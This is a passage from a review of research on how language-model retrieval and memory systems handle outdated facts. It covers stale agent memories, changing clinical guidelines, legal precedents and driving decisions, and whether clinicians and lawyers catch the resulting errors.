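A similarity search often returns the old and new versions of a fact together, because they match the question equally well. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with 892 facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team the cyclist Peter Sagan rode for. The memory stored each version as it arrived, and each question was about the current one. On the 468 facts kept for the final test, ordinary embedding search ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time.

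The table compares three ways of managing the memory. The last two columns show how often Qwen2.5-14B answered correctly from the top five results.

| Method | Current version ranked first | Correct answers, no dates shown | Correct answers, dates shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 46.4% | 55.8% | 95.9% |
| Newer of the top two moved to first place | 92.5% | 32.9% | 95.7% |
| New version overwrites the old one | **97.2%** | **97.9%** | **97.9%** |

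Moving the newer version to the top doubled the ranking score but made the answers worse. The old version was still in the prompt, which had no dates to indicate what the order meant. When Murshed reversed the order of the same results, the method went from losing 22.9 points to gaining 13.9. A second model, GLM-4.6, gained 6.6 points with the original order.

Dates helped a lot in Murshed's test but very little in the test by Ahmed and colleagues, probably because Murshed's models usually had both versions and could use the dates to tell which was newer. Ahmed's models had only the outdated document and nothing to compare its date with.

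Overwriting works only if the program detects that two statements concern the same fact. When later statements used short names, such as "Ebrard" for the politician Marcelo Ebrard, a program that matched full names put the current version first 16.9% of the time, while one that matched statements by their embeddings did so 51.3% of the time.

Detecting that a fact has changed doesn't help if the search doesn't use that information. Graphiti, one of the memory systems Murshed tested on 150 of the facts, correctly flagged 157 of 179 outdated versions, but its default search didn't use the flags. Using them raised the share of correct answers from 59% to 89%. Another method, ERASE, edited or deleted old entries when new ones arrived. When a smaller model made the decisions, ERASE also deleted facts about people not mentioned in the new statement, and the search could no longer return any version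 of 13% of the facts.

Telling a model which version is newer does not always help. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replaced lower ones. Qwen2.5-7B answered all 74 questions correctly when given the latest fact and three unrelated statements. Its accuracy fell to 44.6% when the outdated version of the fact replaced one of the unrelated statements. The accuracy of the newer Qwen3-14B fell only to 87.8%.

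But many of these "updates" were false. One named Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* in place of Pierre Beaumarchais, who wrote it. The old statement therefore matched the model's existing knowledge, so the drop can't be attributed to its age alone.

### Larger models and misleading dates

*The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026), a study from the payments company PayPal, tested whether larger models are better at ignoring stale notes. In one scenario, an up-to-date calendar entry puts a meeting in Room B, while a stale note in the agent's memory puts it in Room A. The researchers tested four small Qwen3 models on 150 such scenarios and made the note look increasingly current, partly by giving it a later date than the calendar entry.

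A related test compared accuracy when the prompt contained the current and outdated values unmarked, when it gave the date and source of each, and when it contained only the current value.

| Model | Followed a plain stale note | Followed the most current-looking note | Correct, unmarked | Correct, dates and sources shown | Correct, stale value removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 19% | 63% | 49% | 79% | 95% |
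| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 72% | 43% | 72% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 93% | 37% | 90% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | **100%** | 41% | 95% | 100% |

The largest model was the best at ignoring a plain stale note, but it was also the most likely to follow one that looked new. Dating the note just one day after the calendar entry sharply increased how often models followed it. Larger models also read the dates more accurately, which probably made them easier to mislead with a false one. Following the later note is hard to call unreasonable, since later notes are usually the better guide, so the result is more a warning about false dates than about the models' judgement.

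In another 150 scenarios the prompt contained no current information, so the models had only the stale note to rely on, and all four acted on it at least 92% of the time. Hu and Ramachandran also found that presenting the same stale value as a document instead of a memory made little difference to the largest model, so the problem is not specific to agent memory.

### Changes that nobody announces

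People seldom tell an assistant that something they said earlier is no longer true. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says they cycle to work and months later mentions a broken leg. The user never says they have stopped cycling, but an assistant that remembers both conversations should not suggest a bike route for the coming week.

STALE contains 400 such scenarios, hidden in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In half of them, the new information concerns the same circumstance as the old, as when someone who lives in Seattle sets up utilities for a flat in Portland. In the other half it affects the old fact indirectly, like the broken leg. Each scenario comes with three questions:

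- Does the user still cycle to work?
- Since the user cycles every day, what maintenance does the bike need?
- How should the user get to work this week?

The first asks directly whether the old fact still holds, the second wrongly assumes that it does, and the third requires the model to apply the change without a reminder. Each pair of figures in the table lists direct changes before indirect ones.

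| System | Recognized the change | Rejected the false assumption | Adapted its advice | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | **92%** / 69% | 30% / 14% | **71% / 55%** | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 4% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% / 10% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 2% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 91% / **89%** | **78% / 75%** | 32% / 43% | **68.0%** |

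Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized 92% of the direct changes when asked about them, but accepted the old fact in 70% of cases when the question assumed it. This is worrying for ordinary use, because people who have forgotten that something has changed will ask questions that assume the old fact.

Some of the expected inferences are debatable. In one of the paper's examples, models are expected to infer that a user who finds a bark scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat has moved away from Portland, but the user might be on holiday. The models in the table also date from early 2026 or before. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro shows that results can vary widely even among models released within weeks of each other.

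Chao and colleagues built CUPMem as a remedy. When new information arrives, a language model looks for older memories that the information might affect, even indirectly, and marks each as still valid, stale, replaced or unknown. The system can then reject a stale memory even when a question assumes it is true. CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, but the system still adapted its advice in fewer than half of the scenarios.

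Most existing memory systems did much worse, and the best of them, LightMem, shows why. It retrieved the new information for 77.5% of the questions that mentioned the old fact. But when that information first arrived, LightMem had marked only 3.3% of the related old entries it found as needing an update, so it kept both versions and the model had to work out which was current.

### Updating clinical recommendations

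Doctors need to know the current recommendation, and sometimes also the one that applied when an earlier patient was treated. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 721 multiple-choice questions about guidelines that had changed. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the outdated one 15% of the time. When the models were asked what an older guideline recommended, their accuracy was between a quarter and just over half of their accuracy on current guidelines.

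For some of the changes, the researchers also asked whether the old and new recommendations were valid in each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5's answers switched at the right time for only 3.6% of the changes. For 78%, the answers formed no coherent pattern, so the model might accept a recommendation for one year, reject it for the next and accept it again later.

Letting GPT-5 search the medical literature raised its accuracy on current guidelines by 5.6 points with one set of tools and lowered it by 3.2 with another. In one failure that Guan and colleagues describe, the model found the right guideline but also retrieved conflicting web pages, and it answered incorrectly.

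In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave models the old recommendation along with evidence from the updated guideline, so the models did not have to search for it. They tested 14 models on 1,709 revisions, such as a new dose or a narrower group of eligible patients. Another language model judged whether each answer reflected the change, was clinically correct, and included everything the revision required.

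| Model | Recognized the revision | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | **98.0%** | **91.6%** | **77.9%** |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

Two clinicians reviewed 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers and found a similar gap. They judged that 144 did not fully incorporate the revision, and that 61 of these were clinically incorrect. The other 83 were incomplete but still acceptable.

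Only 5.9% of Qwen3-4B's answers retained outdated content, which explains only a minor part of this gap. More often the model left something out, such as a condition that patients had to meet. Prompting it to put the new evidence first reduced outdated content to 4.3% and raised clinical correctness to 82.6%, but had no clear effect on full incorporation. Zeng and colleagues therefore found two problems with different remedies, and a warning about outdated guidance addresses only the smaller problem of retained content.

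### What each remedy needs

Ranking newer documents higher is the simplest remedy. Ahmed and colleagues tested a search that weighted similarity and recency equally, with a small bonus for wording that indicated a replacement. Each question had one current document and two outdated ones. With correct dates, this reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o, but more than half of their correct answers were still overturned. With incorrect dates, the search never chose the current document. Recency also doesn't show whether old guidance still holds, which was also the objection to deleting old cases after a fixed time.

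None of this affects other memories that relied on the outdated one. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) address this in *PACMI* with a provenance graph, which links each memory to those derived from it, much as Leake's earlier work did for cases. Suppose a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco. PACMI marks the Sydney address as superseded, a commuting estimate based on it as needing verification, and a plan based on that estimate as historical only. Unaffected memories stay active. PACMI deletes nothing, so it can still answer questions about the user's life in Sydney. A system that rewrote old memories in place answered only 42% of such historical questions correctly.

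On 300 questions, the PACMI method made 3 errors and the next-best method made 29. Almost all the improvement came from the 100 questions that assumed an outdated fact. PACMI checks for such assumptions before answering, and without that check its errors on these questions rose from 3 to 50.

The evidence for following the links is weaker. Without that step, total errors rose from 3 to 11, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). The test memories held only six older records each, so the model usually received the new information anyway. Wang and colleagues also supplied the links themselves. A working agent would have to record the links as it went or infer them from text, and mistakes could make it discount good memories or keep bad ones.

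The next table compares the remedies. The gains come from different tests, so they don't show which remedy is best.

| Remedy | Measured effect | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rank newer documents higher | overturned answers fell by 4.6 to 10.0 points | correct publication dates |
| Show the date of each version | Qwen2.5-14B rose from 55.8% to 95.9% with similarity search | correct dates, and both versions in the prompt |
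| State when the old guidance stopped applying | Qwen2.5-72B switched answers in all 50 cases, up from 6 | the date of the change |
| Remove the stale value before the model answers | Qwen3-8B rose from 41% to 100% | a reliable way to identify the stale value |
| Check old memories when news arrives (CUPMem) | GPT-4o-mini rose from 8.7% to 68.0% | categories of facts that can affect each other, and extra calls to a model |
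| Trace dependent memories and check assumptions (PACMI) | 99% correct, against 90% for the next-best method | links between memories, and extra calls to a model |

The last four do much of the work when something changes rather than when the model answers. This is feasible for official guidance, because the body that replaces a guideline knows which one it is replacing and could publish that information in machine-readable form. But a user who breaks a leg won't go through an assistant's memory to mark the entries about cycling, so a model has to infer that the injury affects them.

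### When the model already knew the answer

An outdated document, like a mismatched record, does the most damage when the model would have answered correctly without it. The formula used earlier for misleading records gives a rough estimate of how many documents can be outdated before retrieval lowers accuracy. Llama-3.1-70B answered 74% of the medical questions correctly alone and 100% with current documents. With outdated documents it would score about 7%, if the questions it had missed alone stayed wrong. Retrieval would then help only if fewer than 28% of the documents were outdated. GPT-5.5 answered about 95% correctly alone, assuming it saw the same 87 questions. If current documents corrected its few mistakes, retrieval would help only if fewer than about 5% were outdated. Both estimates are for a model given one short document presented as authoritative. The limit could be far higher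 for a model that saw both versions with their dates.

Telling models to trust their own knowledge instead would bring back the problem that retrieval was meant to solve. In another test, Ahmed and colleagues found that all 12 models did worse on recent medical reversals than on long-settled ones. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, scored 87% on the recent reversals and 100% on the long-settled ones. When a reversal is recent, the model's knowledge may be out of date, and the retrieved document may correct it.

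A disagreement between a model's own answer and a retrieved document is useful information that a pure case-based reasoner could not produce. A system could answer each question with and without the document and flag any change. This would have caught all 74 of GPT-5.5's overturned medical answers, because the model had answered each question correctly without the document. It would also flag every answer that a current document had corrected, so someone would still have to find out which source was out of date.

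## Retrieval in clinical, legal and driving decisions

Most experiments so far have tested a single step, such as ranking records or rejecting an old fact. In a hospital or law firm, the steps follow one another, and the person who acts on the result is usually a doctor or lawyer with little time. Someone harmed by a mistake may never learn that a search was involved.

### What medical searches return

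In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 18 medical experts judge each step of a typical medical RAG system on 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the US licensing exam. For each question, they listed the facts an adequate answer must contain. The system searched a mixed collection of medical texts and passed the 16 closest passages to GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model.

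Only 21.8% of these passages contained any of the required facts, and for 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages did. Some passages shared only words with the question. A question about whether poison ivy is contagious retrieved passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used them in its answer. Other passages were on the right topic but didn't answer the question. GPT-4o's answer gave 400 mg as the safest single dose of ibuprofen, citing a study that used that dose but didn't examine its safety.

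The models also chose badly among the passages they received. GPT-4o cited fewer than half of the relevant ones, and most of the retrieved passages it cited were irrelevant. The experts judged 68.0% of GPT-4o's answers factual without retrieval and 62.0% with it, while Llama's share fell from 39.5% to 38.5%.

Kim and colleagues then traced each required fact through the system. The table shows how often the models' answers included it.

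| Evidence for the fact | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with retrieval | Llama alone | Llama with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7% | **66.8%** | 51.9% | **57.1%** |
| Retrieved but not cited | **63.2%** | 58.8% | **52.0%** | 50.7% |
| Not retrieved | **58.1%** | 56.4% | **46.7%** | 39.4% |

When the search missed the evidence, the models left out facts they would otherwise have included. The first row probably makes retrieval look slightly better than it is, because a model that cites a passage is likely to be using it to state the fact.

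Retrieval worked better when the model reasoned about each question before searching and a filter trained on the experts' judgements removed irrelevant passages. In a later test, this method beat ordinary retrieval for all nine models, but the strongest models still did better with no retrieval. On published cases from the medical journal *JAMA*, ordinary retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's score by 5.0 percentage points. The improved version lowered it by 1.0 point and raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 5.0 points. The earlier formula for misleading records predicts this pattern. However, these cases mostly test published knowledge, not the contents of a patient's records or a hospital's protocols.

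Reasoning before the search can also misdirect it. In one child's case, the model's initial hypothesis was a parvovirus infection, and it based its search on that. It never retrieved the evidence for the right diagnosis, ehrlichiosis, a disease spread by ticks.

### Answering from a single set of guidelines

A narrower collection is easier to search. Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, built a system for 300 guidelines from NICE, which issues national clinical guidance in the UK. They split the guidelines into 10,195 passages and tested keyword and embedding search. A search combining the two ranked the right passage first for 81% of 7,901 test queries and put it in the top ten for 99.1%. Seven clinical experts rated the final answers and scored GPT-4.1's accuracy at 98.7%. On average, each expert found one unsafe answer from GPT-4.1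 and three from o4-mini.

These results look far better than Kim and colleagues' partly because the task was easier. Each test query had a known passage to find, whereas many of Kim's questions needed several facts from different places. A clinician also has to know which condition to ask about. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) had Gemini 3.8 Flash choose up to five of 354 articles from BMJ Best Practice, a clinical reference work. It found the right article for 97.3% of questions about treatment, where the condition was usually known or suspected, but for 56.1% of questions about diagnosis.

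Lewis and colleagues describe a chatbot for University College London Hospital that uses the old "retrieve and propose" arrangement. It only displays passages from the hospital's guidelines word for word, without generating answers. In a test on six short documents, it found all the critical information.

Guidelines also change, and the NICE system's copy dates from 16 July 2025. *SentryLine* (Kumar, Najpande and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for cancer guidelines that the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) updates continually. The system compares guidelines from different years, and its checker can mark a claim as outdated only if it quotes a passage that replaces it. Kumar and colleagues tested the system on questions that mentioned an outdated standard alongside the current one. The table shows the percentage of fully correct answers.

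| System | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 56.5% | 21.3% |
| Keyword search | 50.9% | **62.0%** |
| Embedding search | 43.5% | 53.7% |
| SentryLine | **59.3%** | 50.9% |

SentryLine barely improved on Gemini alone, and with DeepSeek it did worse than plain keyword search. Its advantage was larger and more consistent on questions that required multi-step reasoning. ASCO's own assistant, already available to clinicians, gave fully correct answers to only 13.3% of the questions about outdated standards. Kumar and colleagues describe it as deliberately conservative, and cautious answers score lower when they are graded on completeness.

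### A trial with patients

These scores don't measure whether patients do better. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) measured this in a randomized trial at 16 Kenyan clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Their system, AI Consult, used fixed instructions designed to follow Kenyan guidelines and did not run a search for each patient, so the trial is not evidence about retrieval. It does test what happens when busy clinicians receive a model's advice.

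The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in medicine, to work with or without AI Consult. As an officer typed notes, GPT-4o checked them and displayed a green, yellow or red signal with its suggestions. Research assistants phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. Doctors who didn't know which group a patient was in then decided whether the treatment had failed, for example because the patient had returned with the same symptoms or needed emergency care.

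Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a modest benefit or a slight harm is still possible.

AI Consult did improve the clinicians' notes. Experts more often judged the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had used it. Lewis and colleagues describe an earlier study of more than 39,000 visits in the same network, which reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 12.7% fewer treatment errors. Such improvements may not visibly change outcomes within two weeks, since many primary care patients recover anyway.

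### Legal research tools

Legal publishers added language models to their databases of statutes and court decisions, and some advertised the results as free of hallucinations, according to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*. Varun Magesh and colleagues tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that they hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 alone, according to the abstract quoted in LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* Some answers cited nonexistent sources, and others cited real sources that didn't support the claim. The study appeared in a journal in April 2025 and covers older versions of the products.

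In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested newer tools that compare laws across the 50 US states. They asked the tools 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance and checked the answers against a survey by US Department of Labor lawyers.

| System | Accuracy | Share of "yes" answers found | Share of its "yes" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering yes | 50% | 100% | 50% |
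| Westlaw AI | 58% | 91% | 50% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 29% | 69% |
| STARA | **83%** | 87% | **76%** |

The two commercial products failed in opposite ways. For example, one question was whether a state may deduct food-stamp debts from unemployment payments. Lexis+ AI left Alabama off its list of states that allow this, although Alabama does. Westlaw AI wrongly included Alaska, which has no such law, and cited unrelated sections. A lawyer can catch a wrongly included state by reading the cited section, but an omitted state comes with no citation to check.

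Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per query, so Afane and colleagues had to cut the background information they gave the other tools. Some of the researchers had also helped to build STARA, an academic tool that adds definitions and cross-references to each section of a statute before a language model reads it. When they investigated STARA's apparent errors, many turned out to be omissions by the government's lawyers, and its accuracy rose from 83% to 92%. They did not correct the commercial tools' scores in the same way, so the fair comparison is between those scores and STARA's original 83%.

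AI research tools can still do better than the people they assist. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that both legal and general-purpose products were more accurate than lawyers. But participation was voluntary for companies, and one withdrew before the final results came out.

### Precedents that no longer hold

Legal publishers employ editors to flag precedents that later courts have overruled or criticized, but earlier studies found that the leading services missed or mislabelled many of them. In *Validate Your Authority*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested whether language models could recognize how a later decision had treated an earlier one. They used 239 real citations, and in nearly all of them the later decision criticized or limited the earlier one.

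The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose an acceptable category 79.1% of the time. It missed 9 of the 30 citations that marked a precedent as overruled or otherwise invalidated. The researchers gave it the paragraphs that discussed the precedent, so it didn't have to find them. Newer models may miss fewer, and the test doesn't measure how often a research tool recommends an overruled case in practice.

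Statutes are easier to keep current because they have effective and expiry dates. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested a system that works out which date a question concerns and searches only the provisions in force on that date. Removing this filter reduced accuracy substantially, while whether the system searched by embeddings or by table of contents made little difference. Publication dates would not work as well because, as *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) points out, a document can be published before the one it replaces.

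The developers of a tool for American public defenders decided not to search case law because they considered a search that can't identify reversed decisions too unreliable. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites an estimate that higher courts reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions. The tool instead searches the defenders' own past briefs, along with internal documents and public directives that include alerts about overturned cases. The tool relies on colleagues to keep the alerts up to date, and an old brief may still cite a case that a court has since overturned.

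Even a valid precedent can lead a model toward the wrong decision. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), seven models decided requests under written rules after reading similar past cases. Four followed the recorded decisions, and DeepSeek did so even when told not to rely on them. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol showed no tendency to follow them.

The cases still influenced the models without their recorded decisions. All six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests after reading past cases whose facts called for approval than after reading ones whose facts called for denial, perhaps because a request looks weaker beside strong ones. Under Horty's rule, an approved precedent can require approval of a stronger request but can never count against it.

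### Choosing an evasive manoeuvre

A driver about to hit another car has a second or two to act, far less time than a lawyer has to check a precedent. Gan, Dao and Zettsu (2025) tested whether past near-misses could help a model choose what to do in *Case-based Reasoning Augmented Large Language Model Framework for Decision Making*. From a Japanese collection of more than 220,000 dashcam recordings, they took 1,000 that each lasted about 15 seconds and ended with the driver avoiding an accident.

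Each case in their library contained the type of danger, a written description of the scene, the manoeuvre the driver chose and a justification for it. There were seven types of danger, such as a conflict with a merging vehicle, and eight manoeuvres, such as braking hard while steering left. For a new scene, the system retrieved the cases with the same type of danger whose descriptions had the closest embeddings. A language model then recommended a manoeuvre, which the researchers counted as correct if it matched what the driver had done.

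The researchers stored 900 cases and tested the system on the other 100. Similar examples consistently worked better than random ones. Gemma 2 27B, for instance, was right 90% of the time with no examples, 80% with one random example and 94% with similar ones. Models often did worse with a single random example than with none. DeepSeek-R1 got worse as the researchers added examples, whether similar or random.

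The rise from 90% to 94% is a difference of four scenes out of 100 and could be chance. The harm from random examples is clearer. The embeddings' contribution is harder to judge, because the similar examples always shared the target's type of danger and the random ones apparently did not have to. Choosing random examples of the same type would have separated the effect of the embeddings from the effect of matching the type.

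The test is also a long way from controlling a car:

- People checked every scene description before the model used it. A car would have to rely on whatever its cameras and software detected.
- The recordings continued for five seconds after the critical moment. If the descriptions drew on those seconds, they may have revealed things the driver could not yet know.
- The model chose a type of manoeuvre, such as "emergency braking", but not how hard to brake or when to start.
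- Nobody tested what would have happened next. A different manoeuvre from the driver's might have been just as safe, or might have caused a crash.

ISAC's air traffic controllers also often disagreed about the right solution, so matching one person's choice is an imperfect measure of safety. The library also contains only cases in which the driver escaped, whereas CLAVIER's operators kept failed loads as warnings. Gan and colleagues leave road trials to future work, along with simulated driving in which the model's choices change what happens next.

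### Can professionals catch the mistakes?

Most of these systems depend on a person to notice when the search or the model has gone wrong. The table shows who that is, and how the result of a decision could change what the system retrieves next time.

| System | What it retrieves | Who checks the answer | How results could reach the collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICE system | national guidelines | the clinician | NICE revises a guideline |
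| SentryLine | cancer guidelines | automatic checks, then the clinician or patient | ASCO revises a guideline |
| Commercial legal tools | statutes and court decisions | the lawyer | a legislature or court changes the law |
| Public defenders' tool | past briefs, internal documents and directives | the defender | a colleague adds a brief or an alert |
| Gan and colleagues' system | past near-misses | researchers, during the test | the system adds new events and their outcomes |

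Only the driving system is designed to store the outcomes of individual decisions, and in the test its library stayed fixed at 900 cases.

*AI-Voyager* (2026) summarizes research showing that people tend to rely too much on AI recommendations, and that explanations correct this mainly when they make the advice easier to check. A link to a source makes some errors very easy to catch. For example, a lawyer who clicks on an invented case will find nothing there. But to discover that a real case doesn't support a claim, the lawyer has to read it, and *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) notes that this can take substantial legal analysis. Automatic checkers have the same weakness. In a test described in *From Process to Evidence* (2026), AI models reliably found non-existent cases planted in legal briefs, but did not reliably find wrong page references or misrepresented content.

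Newer medical tools seem to have largely eliminated fabricated citations, which are the easiest errors to catch. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined 4,979 citations from OpenEvidence, a commercial tool for clinicians, and confirmed none as fabricated. They did not test whether the sources supported the tool's claims.

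An irrelevant citation is also a poor sign that a statement is false. In Kim and colleagues' study, 97.1% of GPT-4o's statements that cited a relevant passage were factual, as were 95.2% of those that cited an irrelevant one. A doctor who checked every statement with an irrelevant citation would nearly always find it true, and might reasonably stop checking. Citations help even less with omissions, such as a missing warning, because omitted information has no citation to check.

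In two studies, researchers observed what clinicians did with AI advice. In Bergamaschi and colleagues' study, nine primary care physicians divided 200 written scenarios between them and wrote a plan for each. Just over half of the scenarios involved emergency, hospital or specialist care. For each scenario, the physician then saw a recommendation from Gemini 3 Flash, which had searched the web, and could revise the plan. The share of plans that followed BMJ Best Practice rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. After revision, 51 plans were rated higher and 6 were rated lower. The physician added an inappropriate test or treatment in 4.0% of scenarios and dropped a necessary test in 3.5%.

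In one case, a physician reviewed the model's advice as a physician should, rejecting its suggestion to start a thyroid drug before a confirmatory test but accepting the others. However, no group of physicians took a second look without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time. Also, a language model graded the plans against a detailed checklist, which favors long lists of tests that a doctor might have good reason not to order.

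In the Kenyan trial, experts reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts. They rated 91.8% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the officers' responses justified in only 28.4% of cases. Since most of the advice was sound, the officers probably ignored good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. A reviewer who overrides a system this often provides weak protection, because the overrides may have little to do with the quality of the advice.

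Neither study planted wrong answers behind convincing sources and counted how many the clinicians caught. That experiment would test human review more directly.

### Rare and delayed outcomes

A system could in principle learn from what happens to patients, as Memento learned from questions with known answers, but it would have few failures to learn from. The 52 officers who used AI Consult had 102 treatment failures among their patients, about two each over nearly three months, while Lockheed's autoclave operators saw two or three results every day.

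Serious harm is rarer still. Agweyu and colleagues needed about 9,000 patients for a trial designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. They report that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths could take more than 100,000 patients.

Suppose an agent stores a treatment plan that seriously harms one patient in 1,000. After 300 uses, there is a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) that the plan has harmed nobody. If it has harmed one patient, its success rate is 99.7%. A rule that deletes records with poor average results, which worked well for the health-record agent, would keep this plan either way.

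Some harm also appears too late to be useful as feedback. Complications can develop years after a stem-cell transplant, as CARE-PARTNER's developers knew. By then, the agent may have copied the same plan into many other records. In law, a weak argument may go unnoticed until an appeal, or permanently if the two sides settle.

Even a clear outcome can be hard to attribute. If a clinician follows half of the advice and the patient gets worse, the cause might be the advice the clinician followed, the failure to follow the rest, or the disease. The system would need a record of what the clinician did, and even that record would not show what would have happened if the clinician had acted differently.

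Experts can review a sample of decisions without waiting for outcomes, so they can catch a dangerous recommendation before it harms anyone. But this replaces the outcome with an opinion, which can be wrong. The government lawyers in Afane and colleagues' study spent more than six months on their survey and still missed self-employment programmes, or the laws authorizing them, in several states. A system that learned from their answers would have repeated those omissions.
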